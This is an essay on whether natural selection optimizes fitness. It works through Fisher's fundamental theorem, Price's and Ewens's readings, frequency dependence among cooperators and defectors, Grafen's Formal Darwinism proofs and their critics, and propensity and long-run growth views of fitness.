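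Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, found a reading on which Fisher was consistent. Price divided the change in mean fitness into a part due to natural selection and a part due to changes in the environment, and argued that Fisher's theorem concerns only the first. Fisher rarely said this clearly, and Price called one page of the 1930 book "the most confusing published scientific writing I know of". But just before stating the theorem, Fisher referred to the increase in fitness due to changes in gene ratios, which supports Price's reading. Warren Ewens brought this reading to other geneticists' attention in 1989, and it is now the standard one.

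The theorem depends on what Fisher called the average effect of an allele. If we plot each individual's fitness against x, its number of copies of the allele, and fit a straight line, the slope b is the average effect, which is roughly the change in fitness from replacing one copy of the other allele with this one. The additive genetic variance is the part of the variance in fitness that the line accounts for, b²Var(x).

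With fair inheritance and no mutation, the Price equation gives the change in the average number of copies as Δx̄ = Cov(w, x)/w̄, which equals b·Var(x)/w̄. If the slope stayed the same, mean fitness would change by

bΔx̄ = b²Var(x)/w̄.

This is Fisher's theorem for one gene with two alleles. The division by mean fitness is necessary because fitness here is a number of offspring per generation. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* points out that the variance without this division is correct only for growth rates in continuous time, which Fisher used. The theorem also holds for many genes, however they interact, and for any pattern of mating, but it requires a population large enough for chance to average out. *A stochastic field theory for the evolution of quantitative traits* (2024) derives a version for finite populations, with extra terms for chance.

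*The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018) uses an example to show why the theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness. Individuals with two copies of an allele have fitness 1.2, those with one have 1.0 and those with none have 0.9. These groups make up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the population, so mean fitness is 1.0. The best-fitting line relating fitness to number of copies has a slope of about 0.143. Selection raises the allele's share from 40 to 44 per cent, which gives the average individual 0.08 more copies, so Fisher's partial increase in mean fitness is 0.08 × 0.143, or about 0.0114.

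The total increase in mean fitness depends on who mates with whom. It is 0.0074 if individuals mate at random and 0.0220 if they all fertilize themselves. When one-copy individuals fertilize themselves, half of their offspring have either two copies or none, in equal numbers. The average fitness of that half is 1.05, compared with 1.0 for their parents. Random mating has the opposite effect here because it produces more one-copy individuals than this population started with. Fisher's partial increase is 0.0114 in both cases.

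For any number of genes, *Causal attribution by the chain rule* writes the total change as

Δw̄ = Σ b(p′ − p) + Σ p′(b′ − b),

where p is an allele's share, b is its average effect and a prime marks the next generation. There is also a constant in the line, which the sums treat as one more effect with a fixed share of 1. The first sum is Fisher's partial increase. The second covers everything that changes the average effects or the constant, such as weather, crowding, new competitors and new combinations of genes. Fisher counted all of this as a change in the environment, including the changes that selection itself brings about.

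Price concluded that selection in Fisher's sense always improves a species' fitness for the conditions of an instant earlier. He thought that mean fitness, measured by any fixed standard, is about as likely to fall as to rise. This sounds much more pessimistic than Ewens's remark of 1976 because Ewens was considering fitnesses that depend on several genes, while Price also allowed for every change in an organism's surroundings.

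### Cooperators and defectors

When fitness depends on how common each type is (frequency dependence), mean fitness can fall even without the complications of sex. Suppose a population contains cooperators, who produce a benefit that everyone shares, and defectors, who take it without contributing. Offspring are the same type as their parent. If p is the share of cooperators, each cooperator leaves 1 + 3p offspring and each defector leaves 2 + 3p. A defector always leaves one more offspring than a cooperator, but both types leave more when cooperators are more common.

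If half the population cooperates, cooperators leave 2.5 offspring each and defectors leave 3.5, so mean fitness is 3. In the next generation, the share of cooperators is 0.5 × 2.5/3, or about 0.417. Each cooperator then leaves 2.25 offspring and each defector 3.25, so mean fitness falls to 2.83.

Fisher's partial increase is the variance in fitness, 0.25, divided by the mean, 3, or about 0.083. Mean fitness would have risen by this much if the two types had kept their original fitnesses of 2.5 and 3.5. But because there are fewer cooperators, individuals of both types leave an average of 0.25 fewer offspring. The total change in mean fitness is therefore 0.083 − 0.25, or about −0.167.

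The same thing happens in every later generation. After ten generations, fewer than one individual in a hundred cooperates, and the population ends up with only defectors and a mean fitness of 2. A population of only cooperators would have a mean fitness of 4. As mean fitness falls from 3 to 2, Fisher's partial increases add up to +0.5 and the effects of the worsening social environment add up to −1.5.

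On Flint's definition, this population could count as an optimizing system, because it reaches the all-defector state from any mixture that contains some defectors and returns to it if someone adds cooperators later. But this target state has the lowest mean fitness of any possible mixture.

*The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) looks for some other measure of the population's success that always rises under weak selection. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, considers it implausible that frequency-dependent selection maximizes anything closely related to fitness. The share of defectors always rises in the example, but choosing it as the target for that reason alone would invite Flint's objection to orderings of states.

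Frank and Slatkin use a similar analysis to explain why average clutch size doesn't seem to be increasing in many bird species, even though it varies genetically and birds that lay larger clutches leave more offspring. In a model by Fred Cooke and colleagues, a bird's clutch size depends on the size of its territory, which depends on how aggressive the bird is compared with its neighbours. A bird that is 10 per cent more aggressive than average gets 10 per cent more land and can lay more eggs. But if the whole population becomes 10 per cent more aggressive, no bird gains land. Genes for aggression can therefore spread for generations while the average clutch stays the same. The model shows that strong selection is compatible with no overall improvement, although it doesn't establish that this happens in any particular species.

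### Four claims about maximizing fitness

The defectors lower the population's mean fitness, but each of them does better than it would by cooperating. Whether selection maximizes fitness therefore depends on whether we mean individual fitness or the population's mean fitness. It also depends on whether the claim is about the equilibrium a population reaches or the direction in which it changes. Birch uses these two distinctions to separate four claims.

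| | Where the population stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards higher mean fitness |
| Fitness of each individual | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every individual has the feasible traits that maximize its own fitness | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population towards that point |

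MAX-A and MAX-B are false as general claims. Moran's results contradict both, and so does the population of cooperators and defectors, whose mean fitness falls steadily to a stable minimum. Birch mentions models in which a population evolves to a fitness minimum and then splits into two diverging groups, because individuals on either side of the minimum are fitter than those at it.

MAX-C works better under frequency dependence. In the all-defector population, every individual leaves two offspring, and one that cooperated would leave about one. Each is doing as well as it can, given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Grafen describes a less extreme case, in which animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight for it, while doves share it with other doves and give way to hawks. With his figures and the usual rules of the game, each dove in an all-dove population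 would leave 6.25 offspring. A single hawk would leave 7.5, so hawks spread until they make up half the population, and every individual then leaves 5.625. Mean fitness has fallen, but no individual could leave more offspring by switching strategy.

Sickle-cell anaemia is a harder case for MAX-C. At the peak of that landscape, only about 20 per cent of children have the fittest combination, one copy of the allele. About 79 per cent have no protection from malaria and 1 per cent have anaemia. The equilibrium is stable, but most individuals don't have the best feasible traits. MAX-D fails too. If the two alleles start out equally common, half of all children have exactly one copy, and selection reduces that share to 20 per cent. Mean fitness rises from 0.775 to 0.911 while the fittest type becomes less common, the reverse of what happens with the defectors.

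A defender of MAX-C can reply that the sickle-cell equilibrium is only temporary. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before the end of the line. A new mutation might protect against malaria without causing anaemia in anyone, and the population would then move on. Hammerstein argued that the last stop is a Nash equilibrium. Birch replies that no theorem can guarantee a population gets that far, because the right mutations have to occur and the environment has to stay much the same while they spread. This seems correct, and it means that MAX-C has to be checked for each trait separately and is not a general law.

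### Whether Fisher's partial increase is optimization

Fisher's theorem might still support a version of MAX-B. If his partial increase is the part of the change that selection causes, then selection always pushes mean fitness up, even when something else pushes it down harder. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* compares this to gravity, which we can treat as a separate force even though a falling body's path also depends on friction and its starting position.

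Grafen gives the most developed defence of this view. He starts from the requirement that a measure of selection should be zero when all individuals are equally fit. Suppose the figures 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 in his example were heights in metres instead of fitnesses, and everybody had the same number of offspring. Random mating would still lower the mean height by 4 millimetres in one generation, just by rearranging the alleles. Attributing that change to selection would be a mistake. Fisher's partial change meets the requirement because it leaves out the effects of rearrangement.

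Grafen also argues that selection has no foresight, so a measure of it should not include the effects of today's changes on tomorrow's fitnesses. If competition keeps a population at a constant size, the average individual always leaves one descendant, and mean fitness never changes. Useful traits still spread as fast as they would in a growing population, so the total change in mean fitness doesn't measure how well selection is working.

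Birch is not persuaded that the partial increase is all that selection causes, because selection changes allele shares, and those changes often alter the average effects too. In the example of cooperators and defectors, selection removes cooperators, and their absence leaves everyone with 0.25 fewer offspring, without any bad weather or outside competitor. Grafen's point about foresight doesn't remove this difficulty, because if a falling tree blocks a stream, we count the flood among its effects even though the tree has no foresight.

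Okasha has suggested a weaker claim, that the partial increase is what selection would cause in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that when genes interact or fitness depends on frequency, selection changes this environment as it acts, so the environment can't stay constant. The weaker claim then covers only the cases in which MAX-B was already true. Birch prefers Ewens's later interpretation, that the partial increase is the part of the change one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom. This interpretation is not causal, and it fits Grafen's figures, where the partial increase was 0.0114 under both patterns of mating.

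*Causal attribution by the chain rule* offers no way to settle the dispute over whether isolating a force in this way is useful or misleading. In favour of isolating it, the paper points out that the standard method of training neural networks also calculates the effect of each adjustment while holding the others fixed. But the comparison also shows that selection lacks a fixed standard of improvement. Flint's square-root program uses the same slope formula on every pass, so its small improvements accumulate. In the population of cooperators and defectors, each generation improves by the standard of the one before, but that standard keeps changing, and the improvements add up to +0.5 while mean fitness falls by 1.

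Price called this shifting standard a grave defect of the theorem. Grafen replies that organisms have to suit the world they live in, and that a new competitor or disease changes what counts as a good design. He seems to be right about the biology, but he then has to concede that no fixed quantity keeps rising. He claims only that selection is an "improving process", and leaves the question of maximization for elsewhere. The numbers support that description. "Optimization" is a reasonable name for a series of such improvements when conditions stay nearly constant, as they do for the plants if every year is dry, but Fisher's theorem doesn't guarantee that conditions will stay that way.

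In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen (2008) argues that mean fitness is the wrong maximand even where it rises, because biologists who say that selection optimizes usually mean that it leads individuals to have the best traits available to them.

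## Grafen's proofs that link selection to optimization

Field biologists often assume that an animal behaves as if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible, and then work out which behaviour would achieve that. Many mathematical geneticists doubt that this assumption is justified, because they know of no measure of fitness that selection reliably maximizes. Since 1999 Grafen has tried to justify it with proofs, in what he calls the Formal Darwinism Project. His mid-term report, *The formal Darwinism project* (2007), describes the method as linking "the mathematics of motion and the mathematics of optimization". The motion is the change in gene frequencies, which he represents with the Price equation. None of the proofs assumes that an organism or a population encodes fitness, so they make the strongest formal case that selection can have an optimizing character without a stored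 target.

### A problem for an individual

Grafen's simplest optimization programme is

max f(φ), φ ∈ Φ.

Here φ is a phenotype, meaning everything about an individual's body and behaviour. The set Φ contains the phenotypes an individual could have, given the limits of physics, physiology and the available information. The maximand f(φ) measures how successful each phenotype is. Suppose the plants from earlier examples live where every year is dry, and a plant can have either deep roots, which lead to three seedlings, or shallow roots, which lead to one. If f counts seedlings, the solution is deep roots. The programme contains no genes, generations or population, and writing it down doesn't imply that real plants solve it.

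One could also write a programme whose options are the mixtures of genotypes a population could have and whose maximand is mean fitness. Grafen rejects this programme even for populations in which mean fitness does rise, because it poses a different problem from the one field biologists have in mind. They ask how round an eye should be, or how tall an animal should grow. Individuals can differ in such traits, within limits set by what a body can do and what mutations can produce, whereas a mixture of genotypes is a property of the whole population. He concludes that examples of falling mean fitness, such as Moran's, have no bearing on what these biologists claim. He seems to be right, but a population can satisfy their claim while all its members do badly, as the population of defectors does.

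In the Price equation, the change in a gene's share depends on its covariance with relative fitness. Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, gives a reason not to read the maximand directly off this equation. A chick that takes food from its siblings may raise its own fitness and lower theirs. Because the siblings are likely to carry many of the same genes, the genes behind the behaviour may become rarer even though the chick gained. The equation accounts for how many offspring each individual left, but not for whose behaviour was responsible. An optimization programme avoids this problem by specifying the options that one individual controls.

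To connect the equation with the programme, Grafen adds a model of reproduction. An individual's genotype fixes its phenotype, and its phenotype fixes how many successful gametes it has, meaning eggs or sperm that end up in offspring. He chooses this number as the maximand, though for the plants we can keep counting seedlings. The model allows any relation between genotype and phenotype, so the results apply to any number of genes, however they interact. But it assumes that no individual's phenotype affects another's success, which excludes social behaviour.

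### Scope and potential for selection

Grafen also needs to state, in terms of genes, that selection can produce no further change. He does this with two conditions that must both hold.

There is *no scope for selection* if we should expect no gene's share of the population to change. "Gene" here includes weighted sums of the shares of several alleles, as well as imaginary genes that we can assign to any individuals we like. There is therefore scope for selection whenever some individuals leave more offspring than others, even if no real gene causes the difference.

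There is *no potential for selection* if no available alternative phenotype would spread. To test a phenotype, we take one individual out of a population of n, give it that phenotype instead of its own, and mark it with an imaginary gene that nobody else has. If everyone left the same number of offspring before, and the new phenotype adds δ to this individual's number, then

Cov(marker, offspring) = δ(n − 1)/n².

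The marker gene spreads if δ is positive and not otherwise.

Suppose 100 plants all have shallow roots and leave one seedling each. There is no scope for selection, because they all do equally well. But if one of them had deep roots, it would leave three seedlings, so δ is 2 and the covariance is 0.0198. Its marker gene would rise from 1 plant in 100 to 3 in 102, so there is potential for selection. If all 100 plants have deep roots, the only alternative is shallow roots, for which δ is −2. That population has neither scope nor potential for selection.

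### The proofs

Grafen proves that, with fair inheritance, every individual is optimal if and only if no allele can spread by selection. Inheritance is fair when each of a parent's alleles is equally likely to enter each gamete, and a gamete's success doesn't depend on which allele it carries.

Suppose first that every individual solves the programme.

1. Everyone leaves the same number of offspring, because anyone who left fewer than somebody else would not have the best phenotype.
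2. A number that is the same for everyone has zero covariance with any gene, real or imaginary. The selection term in the Price equation is therefore zero.
3. Fair inheritance makes the transmission term zero, because parents pass on their alleles in the proportions in which they carry them. No gene's share changes, so there is no scope for selection.
4. No phenotype in Φ leads to more offspring than the ones these individuals already have. δ is never positive, so there is no potential for selection.

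Now suppose instead that there is neither scope nor potential for selection.

1. No gene's share changes, and fair inheritance again makes the transmission term zero. The selection term must therefore be zero for every possible gene.
2. One possible gene is an imaginary one that only individual i has. Its covariance with offspring number is (wᵢ − w̄)/n, which is zero only if that individual leaves the average number. The same reasoning applies to everyone, so all individuals leave equal numbers.
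3. Because there is no potential for selection, δ is zero or negative for every phenotype in Φ. Nobody could do better with a different phenotype, so everyone solves the programme.

The argument fails without fair inheritance. If everyone has one copy of an allele that gets into 90 per cent of gametes instead of half, the allele's share rises from 50 to 90 per cent in one generation, even if all individuals are optimal and leave the same number of offspring.

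A smaller difficulty is that fair inheritance gives fair results only on average. A parent with one copy of an allele and three offspring can't pass it to exactly half of them. Grafen admits that he ignores this problem in this version of the proofs. He also says that the proofs "mainly just track notation and have little substance". They are useful because they identify every assumption, so he can then change the assumptions one at a time.

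### Adding chance

So far, an individual's phenotype has determined how many offspring it leaves, which rules out chance events such as lightning killing a healthy wolf. To allow for chance, Grafen's proof replaces the number of offspring with a quantity slightly different from the expected number. He warns against assuming in advance that the expected number, though a natural choice, will work.

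He starts with a list of possible "states of nature". Each state specifies everything that is left to chance, from the weather to which allele enters which gamete, and each has a probability. The Price equation holds within every state. Averaging it over all of them gives

E(Δp̄) = Cov(p, E(w/w̄)),

where p is the share of an individual's alleles that are of the type in question, w is its number of successful gametes and w̄ is the population's mean in the same state. Fair inheritance now makes the transmission term exactly zero, because chance deviations in one direction balance those in the other. Genes spread, on average, according to their covariance with E(w/w̄), which is expected relative fitness. With this as the maximand, both proofs go through as before.

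Brandon's steady and fluctuating types both average two offspring, but they differ in expected relative fitness. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and the fluctuating type leaves three offspring in a good year and one in a bad year, while the steady type always leaves two. If the two types are equally common, mean fitness is 2.5 in a good year and 1.5 in a bad one. The steady type's relative fitness is 0.8 in a good year and 1.33 in a bad year, which averages 1.07. The fluctuating type's is 1.2 and 0.67, which averages 0.93. We should therefore expect the steady type to gain, because it leaves more offspring than the fluctuating type in bad years, when each offspring makes up a larger part of the next generation.

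The comparison also depends on which types are common. When nearly everyone is of the steady type, the fluctuating type's relative fitness is 1.5 or 0.5, which averages 1. Its expected change in share is therefore zero, and on Grafen's definition there is no potential for selection. Yet after one good year and one bad year, a rare fluctuating lineage has 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original share, and in the long run it will almost certainly dwindle. Grafen's proofs concern the average change over one generation, which can differ from what usually happens over many.

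Because chance affects outcomes, Grafen also has to assume that every individual faces the same problem, which he calls strategic equivalence. Lightning may strike one plant and miss another, but both must have faced the same risk. If deep-rooted plants grew in richer soil than the others, no single programme would represent them all, and an allele could spread because of the soil instead of the roots.

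### What the 2002 paper adds

The more technical 2002 paper allows organisms to respond to cues. For example, a stag may be able to change when it feeds after a rainy summer, even though it can't change the size of its skeleton. An option in the programme is a set of responses, one for each cue, and the maximand is an average over all the situations that might arise. Grafen proves that if there is no scope and no potential for selection, organisms respond to cues as statistical decision theory recommends.

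Grafen also covers populations that have not reached an optimum. If all individuals do equally badly, as with the 100 shallow-rooted plants, there is potential for selection but no scope. If some do better than others, there is scope, and the expected change in every gene's share equals its covariance with expected relative fitness. In the earlier example of plants in the dry year, this covariance is the selection term of 0.25.

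Flint was wary of orderings of states because one can always invent an ordering that a system climbs. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point out that the covariance result leaves almost no such freedom in choosing a maximand, because any two acceptable maximands can differ only by a constant. Suppose that two quantities, F and G, both have the right covariance with every possible gene. Then F − G has zero covariance with every possible gene, including an imaginary gene that matches F − G itself, so F − G must be the same for everyone. Okasha and Paternotte suggest treating the links between selection and optimization as axioms that anything called fitness has to satisfy. They think this would improve on a debate in which some people treat the definition of fitness as a matter of taste.

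The maximand is also the same for all of an organism's traits, however many genes affect each one. Grafen considers this important because it gives a reason to expect the liver, heart and brain to work together as if they had a common goal. But only genes with the same pattern of inheritance share a maximand. Genes on the Y chromosome pass only from father to son, so daughters don't count towards their maximand, and selection on these genes can favour traits that selection on most other genes would not. A single organism can therefore have more than one maximand, which is a problem for the idea that selection has a single target.

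### Whether populations reach the optimum

In 2014 *Biology & Philosophy* published Grafen's *The formal darwinism project in outline* together with several commentaries. In the outline, Grafen repeated that when biologists speak of fitness maximization, they do not mean that a function rises as a population changes. Several critics accepted his proofs but asked what they showed about evolution.

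The proofs don't show that natural populations consist of optimal individuals, or even that we should expect them to. Grafen acknowledged this in 2008. Birch argues that the gap is serious, because having no scope and no potential for selection is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium.

Sickle-cell anaemia shows that it isn't necessary. In the earlier example, the sickle-cell allele settles at one ninth of the copies of its gene, but people with exactly one copy still survive more often than others. If there were a gene carried by all of these people and nobody else, the proportion of people carrying it would rise from 19.8 per cent of children to 21.7 per cent of adults. So there is scope for selection. There is also potential for selection, because an allele that protected everyone who had it would spread.

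The condition isn't sufficient. For example, if every child in one generation has exactly one copy, everyone has the best phenotype and so solves the programme, and there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But when these children reproduce, a quarter of the new generation has no copy and another quarter has two. Mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.775, and selection then takes the population to the equilibrium in the earlier example, so it never returns to the state in which everyone solves the programme.

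Grafen had discussed cases like these in 2002, and Birch quotes him as conceding in 2014 that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". He defends the links by arguing that selection produces design by changing gene frequencies, while mating and the shuffling of genes contribute nothing to design, so a general account of design can leave them out. This explains why the proofs omit the shuffling, but a biologist who wants to know whether to expect well-designed animals has to take it into account.

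Okasha and Paternotte make a similar objection. A field biologist who assumes that animals maximize fitness also assumes that development doesn't severely limit the available phenotypes and that genetics won't prevent the best of them from taking over. Grafen's links would hold even if both assumptions were false. Φ could contain only two poor phenotypes, and the better one would still count as optimal.

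According to Okasha and Paternotte, Grafen calls cases like sickle-cell anaemia exceptional in his outline and says that some of the links hold only trivially in them. A link that begins "if all individuals are optimal" holds trivially in any population where some are not. But every population fits exactly one of three descriptions: all its members are optimal, all are equally far from optimal, or some are further from it than others. Each description has its own link, so two of the three links hold trivially in every population. Okasha and Paternotte also see no basis for calling cases like sickle-cell anaemia exceptional, since interactions between alleles are common.

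Hammerstein's comparison with a streetcar relies on new mutations, which can eventually remove a genetic obstacle, but Grafen's proofs leave out mutation. Grafen thinks that a realistic mutation rate would be unlikely to disturb the results much, and he may be right. But as Birch notes, nothing could ever remove the obstacle in the sickle-cell case without mutation, so the argument about the long run depends on a process that isn't in the model.

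The success of research that assumes fitness maximization may show that such obstacles are rare. Okasha and Paternotte find this plausible, but they seem right to add that the evidence, not Grafen's links, would then justify the assumption. Birch suggests using the theory differently, by starting from traits that look close to optimal, working out what kinds of mating, mutation and social life could have produced them, and testing whether those conditions held.

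### When others affect an individual's success

Frequency dependence is a problem for the maximand itself. The 2002 model excludes it by requiring that an individual's success not depend on what others are like. Later work in the project allowed for social behaviour by replacing an individual's own offspring with inclusive fitness, but according to Birch it left most of the problem unsolved. In his 2014 commentary on the project, Sarkar expressed doubts about maximization under frequency dependence and asked whether selection on inclusive fitness still counts as selection on individuals, the kind the project set out to explain.

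Birch describes a possible answer from Gardner and John Welch, who treat the present mixture of phenotypes as part of everyone's environment. An individual then has a best option at every stage, which in the earlier population of cooperators and defectors is always to defect. But the optimization programme changes from one generation to the next, and the number of offspring a defector has falls from 3.5, when half the population cooperates, to 2, when nobody does.

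Relative fitness doesn't show this decline, because its population average is 1 by definition. When everyone solves the programme, everyone's expected relative fitness is exactly 1, whether they are thriving or nearly extinct. Maximizing it can therefore only mean that no individual would do better with another phenotype, given what the rest are like, and not that the population accumulates ever more of something.

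When the programme changes, selection may also never reach a stable state. In a biological version of rock-paper-scissors, each of three types outcompetes one of the others and loses to the third. Birch points out that Grafen's links hold in such a population too, although one type replaces another without any lasting improvement. Okasha and Paternotte add that standard models of evolutionary games don't always lead to a strategy that rare alternatives can't invade, even if one exists. They doubt that the view of individuals as maximizers will extend to games.

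### The dispute over Fisher's theorem

Grafen presents his project as an extension of Fisher's fundamental theorem that makes the connection with optimization explicit. In *Should we ask for more than consistency of Darwinism with Mendelism?* (2019), he treats the theorem as Fisher's own version of the same project. Ewens has long objected to this use of the theorem, because he denies that Fisher's partial increase is the part of the change that selection causes. Birch also cites Ewens's *Grafen, the Price equations, fitness maximization, optimisation and the fundamental theorem* (2014) for the view that a push towards higher fitness isn't maximization unless the population ends at a maximum.

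In *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020), Grafen traced the disagreement to what each side wants from a theorem. Price, Ewens and the statistician A. W. F. Edwards want a formula for the total change in mean fitness, and Fisher's theorem is inadequate by that standard.

The proofs about optimization don't depend on who is right about Fisher's theorem, because they use the Price equation and fair inheritance instead. The dispute does affect how much we can learn from the results for populations away from the optimum, because those results share the limits of Fisher's partial increase and measure genes only by their effects under present conditions.

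In his response to the 2014 commentaries, Grafen rejected every claim of substantive technical error and welcomed the proposal to treat the links as axioms for fitness. He left open the more basic question of whether an optimization programme is the right way to represent design.

### What "as if maximizing" means

On Grafen's account, a plant acts as if it were maximizing its expected relative fitness when no other phenotype in a stated set, such as a different root depth, would give it more. The theorist, rather than the plant, specifies the set, constructs the quantity to be maximized from a model of reproduction, and compares the options. The proofs assume nothing about what is inside an organism except that its genotype affects its phenotype, so they would apply equally to a bacterium and to an animal that somehow calculated its reproductive prospects.

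The population doesn't contain the programme either. When deep-rooted and shallow-rooted plants grow side by side, the difference in their numbers of seedlings is a kind of comparison, but only between phenotypes that are present. Potential for selection also concerns phenotypes that may never have existed. In a population of 100 shallow-rooted plants, only a biologist considers what would happen if one of them had deep roots.

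Organisms that respond to cues may need to represent something about their surroundings. A seed that germinates only after heavy rain must have some part that reacts to water, and one could argue that this part represents the state of the soil. But the seed doesn't need a part that represents its number of descendants. On Cummins's strict standard, it can execute the rule "germinate when wet" without representing the rule. If no available rule would do better, the seed solves the optimization programme.

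The proofs therefore support a limited claim, that genes spread on average according to a quantity that also defines a problem for individuals. Deep roots are a solution to that problem, in the sense that a genome holds solutions, but the problem itself is stated only in the biologist's description. The proofs don't make selection or its products optimizers under an internal definition. They don't fully satisfy an outcome definition either, because they don't establish that populations reliably reach the optimum.

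## Whether fitness is a target or a record

The quantity maximized in Grafen's account is an expectation, so it has a value before any offspring are born, whereas realized fitness is a record of what happened. If "fitness" means realized fitness, then "selection optimizes fitness" means only that the types that left more descendants left more descendants, which no population could contradict. We can call fitness a target only if we define it so that selection could fail to optimize it.

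### The tautology objection

Critics have often made this complaint about the phrase "survival of the fittest". Byerly argues in *Fitness As a Function* that philosophers who try to answer it tend to overlook a difference between two senses of "fitness". Population geneticists commonly mean the actual rate at which a genotype increases relative to others, whereas Darwin meant how well organisms are adapted. Outcome definitions of optimization face the same complaint when someone chooses the target after the outcome.

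The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty gave the best-known reply in 1979, a year after Brandon made a similar proposal. They argued that fitness is a propensity, meaning a disposition that makes some results more probable than others. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads even if it lands tails eight times out of ten, and a healthy wolf has the same expected fitness whether or not lightning later kills it. On this view, fitness can help explain how many offspring an organism has because it isn't defined as that number.

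Defining fitness as a disposition to leave offspring doesn't yet make the claim about selection testable. "Organisms disposed to leave more offspring will probably leave more" is not much easier to refute than the original tautology. A claim that a particular design gives its bearer this disposition, however, could turn out to be false. Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, describes fitness as both an ecological description and a mathematical predictor. A test needs both, because one has to estimate fitness from what an organism is like and then check whether the estimate predicts how many offspring it leaves.

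For example, suppose a species of bird has bright and dull forms, and offspring look like their parents. A biologist studies predators and mating and estimates that an egg of the bright form has a 0.2 chance of reaching adulthood and that a bright adult will have 15 offspring on average. For the dull form, the figures are 0.3 and 8. Fitness is the product of the two, so it is 3 for the bright form and 2.4 for the dull one. If the forms are equally common now, bright birds should make up about 56 per cent of the next generation. If the biologist counts a large population and finds only 40 per cent, the estimate was wrong. Such predictions sometimes fail. On the ampicillin plates, the most resistant mutants did not always lead the advance, though one might have expected them to leave the most descendants.

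Biologists who study the distant past often have only the record of what happened. Sober points out that if a new trait replaced an old one in several lineages, this can be evidence that the new trait had higher long-term fitness, even though nobody can measure fitness from 60 million years ago. The inference is reasonable, but we can't also use those replacements to test the claim that fitter traits spread. A test would require another lineage, or a study of what the trait does for the organisms that have it.

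### Where populations settle

If we can estimate fitness independently, we can ask whether populations move towards it. Flint's examples in *The ground of optimization* are mostly machines, single organisms and simple physical systems, but his definition also applies to populations. A configuration is then a mixture of types, and a disturbance is anything that changes the mixture.

If every year is dry, the ratio of deep-rooted to shallow-rooted plants in the earlier example triples each generation. If 1 plant in 100 has deep roots at the start, 71 in 100 do after five generations, and more than 99 in 100 after ten. Pulling up nine tenths of the deep-rooted plants along the way sets the population back about two generations, but the ratio then resumes tripling. The target set is the population with only deep roots, and the basin of attraction is every mixture that contains some deep-rooted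 plants. A population with none is outside the basin until a mutation produces one, much as the square-root program is stuck if its guess is exactly zero. The population has little of what Flint calls retargetability, because redirecting it would require changing the weather rather than some small part of the plants.

When fitnesses are constant and each type breeds true, the attractor is therefore the fittest type, and someone who saw only where such populations settle could reasonably conclude that fitness was the target. The same reasoning fails for the cooperators and defectors. Their attractor is a population of defectors, which has the lowest mean fitness of any mixture of the two, so the same observer would have to say that the target was a population of defectors, or even low fitness. We can use Flint's definition to show that selection has a target in a particular population, but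 not that the target is fitness.

Sometimes the attractor is a mixture of forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Darwin used his theory to explain species whose plants have one of two forms of flower, with reproductive organs of different lengths. He thought the difference encouraged plants to cross. If pollen works well only between the two forms, plants of the rarer form have more possible mates, so that form spreads until the two are about equally common. Neither form is then fitter than the other, and the population returns to this proportion after a disturbance.

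It also matters which disturbances we consider. Birch explains that an equilibrium is asymptotically stable if a population that starts nearby stays nearby and converges on it. This is close to Flint's idea of recovery. But new mutants can still invade some equilibria that are stable in this sense. For example, some populations converge on a fitness minimum, where any nearby mutant can invade, and then split in two. Whether these minima are attractors on Flint's definition depends on whether we count a new mutant as a disturbance.

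### Expected offspring and long-run growth

Even when an organism's prospects don't depend on how common each type is, it can be unclear which type is fittest. Suppose that members of type A always leave 2 offspring each. Members of type B leave 4 each in a good year and an average of 0.9 in a bad year. Good and bad years are equally likely, and parents die after breeding.

B's expected number of offspring is (4 + 0.9)/2 = 2.45, which is higher than A's. But as in Brandon's example, descendants multiply, so long-term growth depends on the geometric mean, which is the constant yearly factor that would produce the same growth as the actual sequence of years. For B it is √(4 × 0.9), or about 1.90, which is lower than A's 2.

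When B is rare, the whole population roughly doubles every year. B's share therefore doubles in a good year and falls to 45 per cent of what it was in a bad year. The average of these factors is 1.225, so B's expected share rises over one generation. Yet after one good year and one bad year, B's share is only 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 times its original value.

Sober explains this kind of result with a more extreme case. A population of 10 has an even chance each year of tripling or dying out. Its expected size after three years is 33.75, but it has a seven in eight chance of being extinct by then and a one in eight chance of having 270 members. The average is high only because of the unlikely case in which the population triples every year.

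The same thing happens to B, but much more slowly. If A and B start with equal numbers, the expected number of B's descendants after 20 years is 58 times the number of A's. But the most likely outcome is ten years of each kind, which leaves B with about a third as many descendants as A. The chance that B is ahead is 41 per cent after 20 years, 24 per cent after 100 years and about 1 per cent after 1,000. B will almost certainly dwindle in the end, but a biologist who watched for a few decades might see it do well.

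Grafen's maximand, expected relative fitness, doesn't determine whether A or B is fitter either, because whichever type is rare has a higher value than the common type around it.

Offspring may not even be the right thing to count, as Sober argues using R. A. Fisher's theory of the sex ratio. Suppose one mother has five sons and five daughters, and another has ten daughters. By number of offspring, they are equally fit. But suppose females outnumber males by two to one in the next generation. Since every child has one father and one mother, males will average twice as many children as females. If each daughter has two children and each son has four, the first mother will have 30 grandchildren and the second only 20. Selection will favour having sons, but we can see why only by looking two generations ahead.

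Sober thinks that we often don't have to choose between short-term and long-term fitness. One baby may be more likely than another to reach the age of 20 but less likely to reach 60, and there is no puzzle about which "really" has the better prospects. This is right if fitness is a tool for prediction, because different predictions need different quantities, but it is less satisfying if fitness is supposed to be a target. In the example of A and B, long-run growth is the best candidate for the target on an outcome definition with a long time horizon, because it identifies the type that will take over. With a horizon of one generation, the answer for a rare B is the opposite, and nothing in the population determines which horizon to use.

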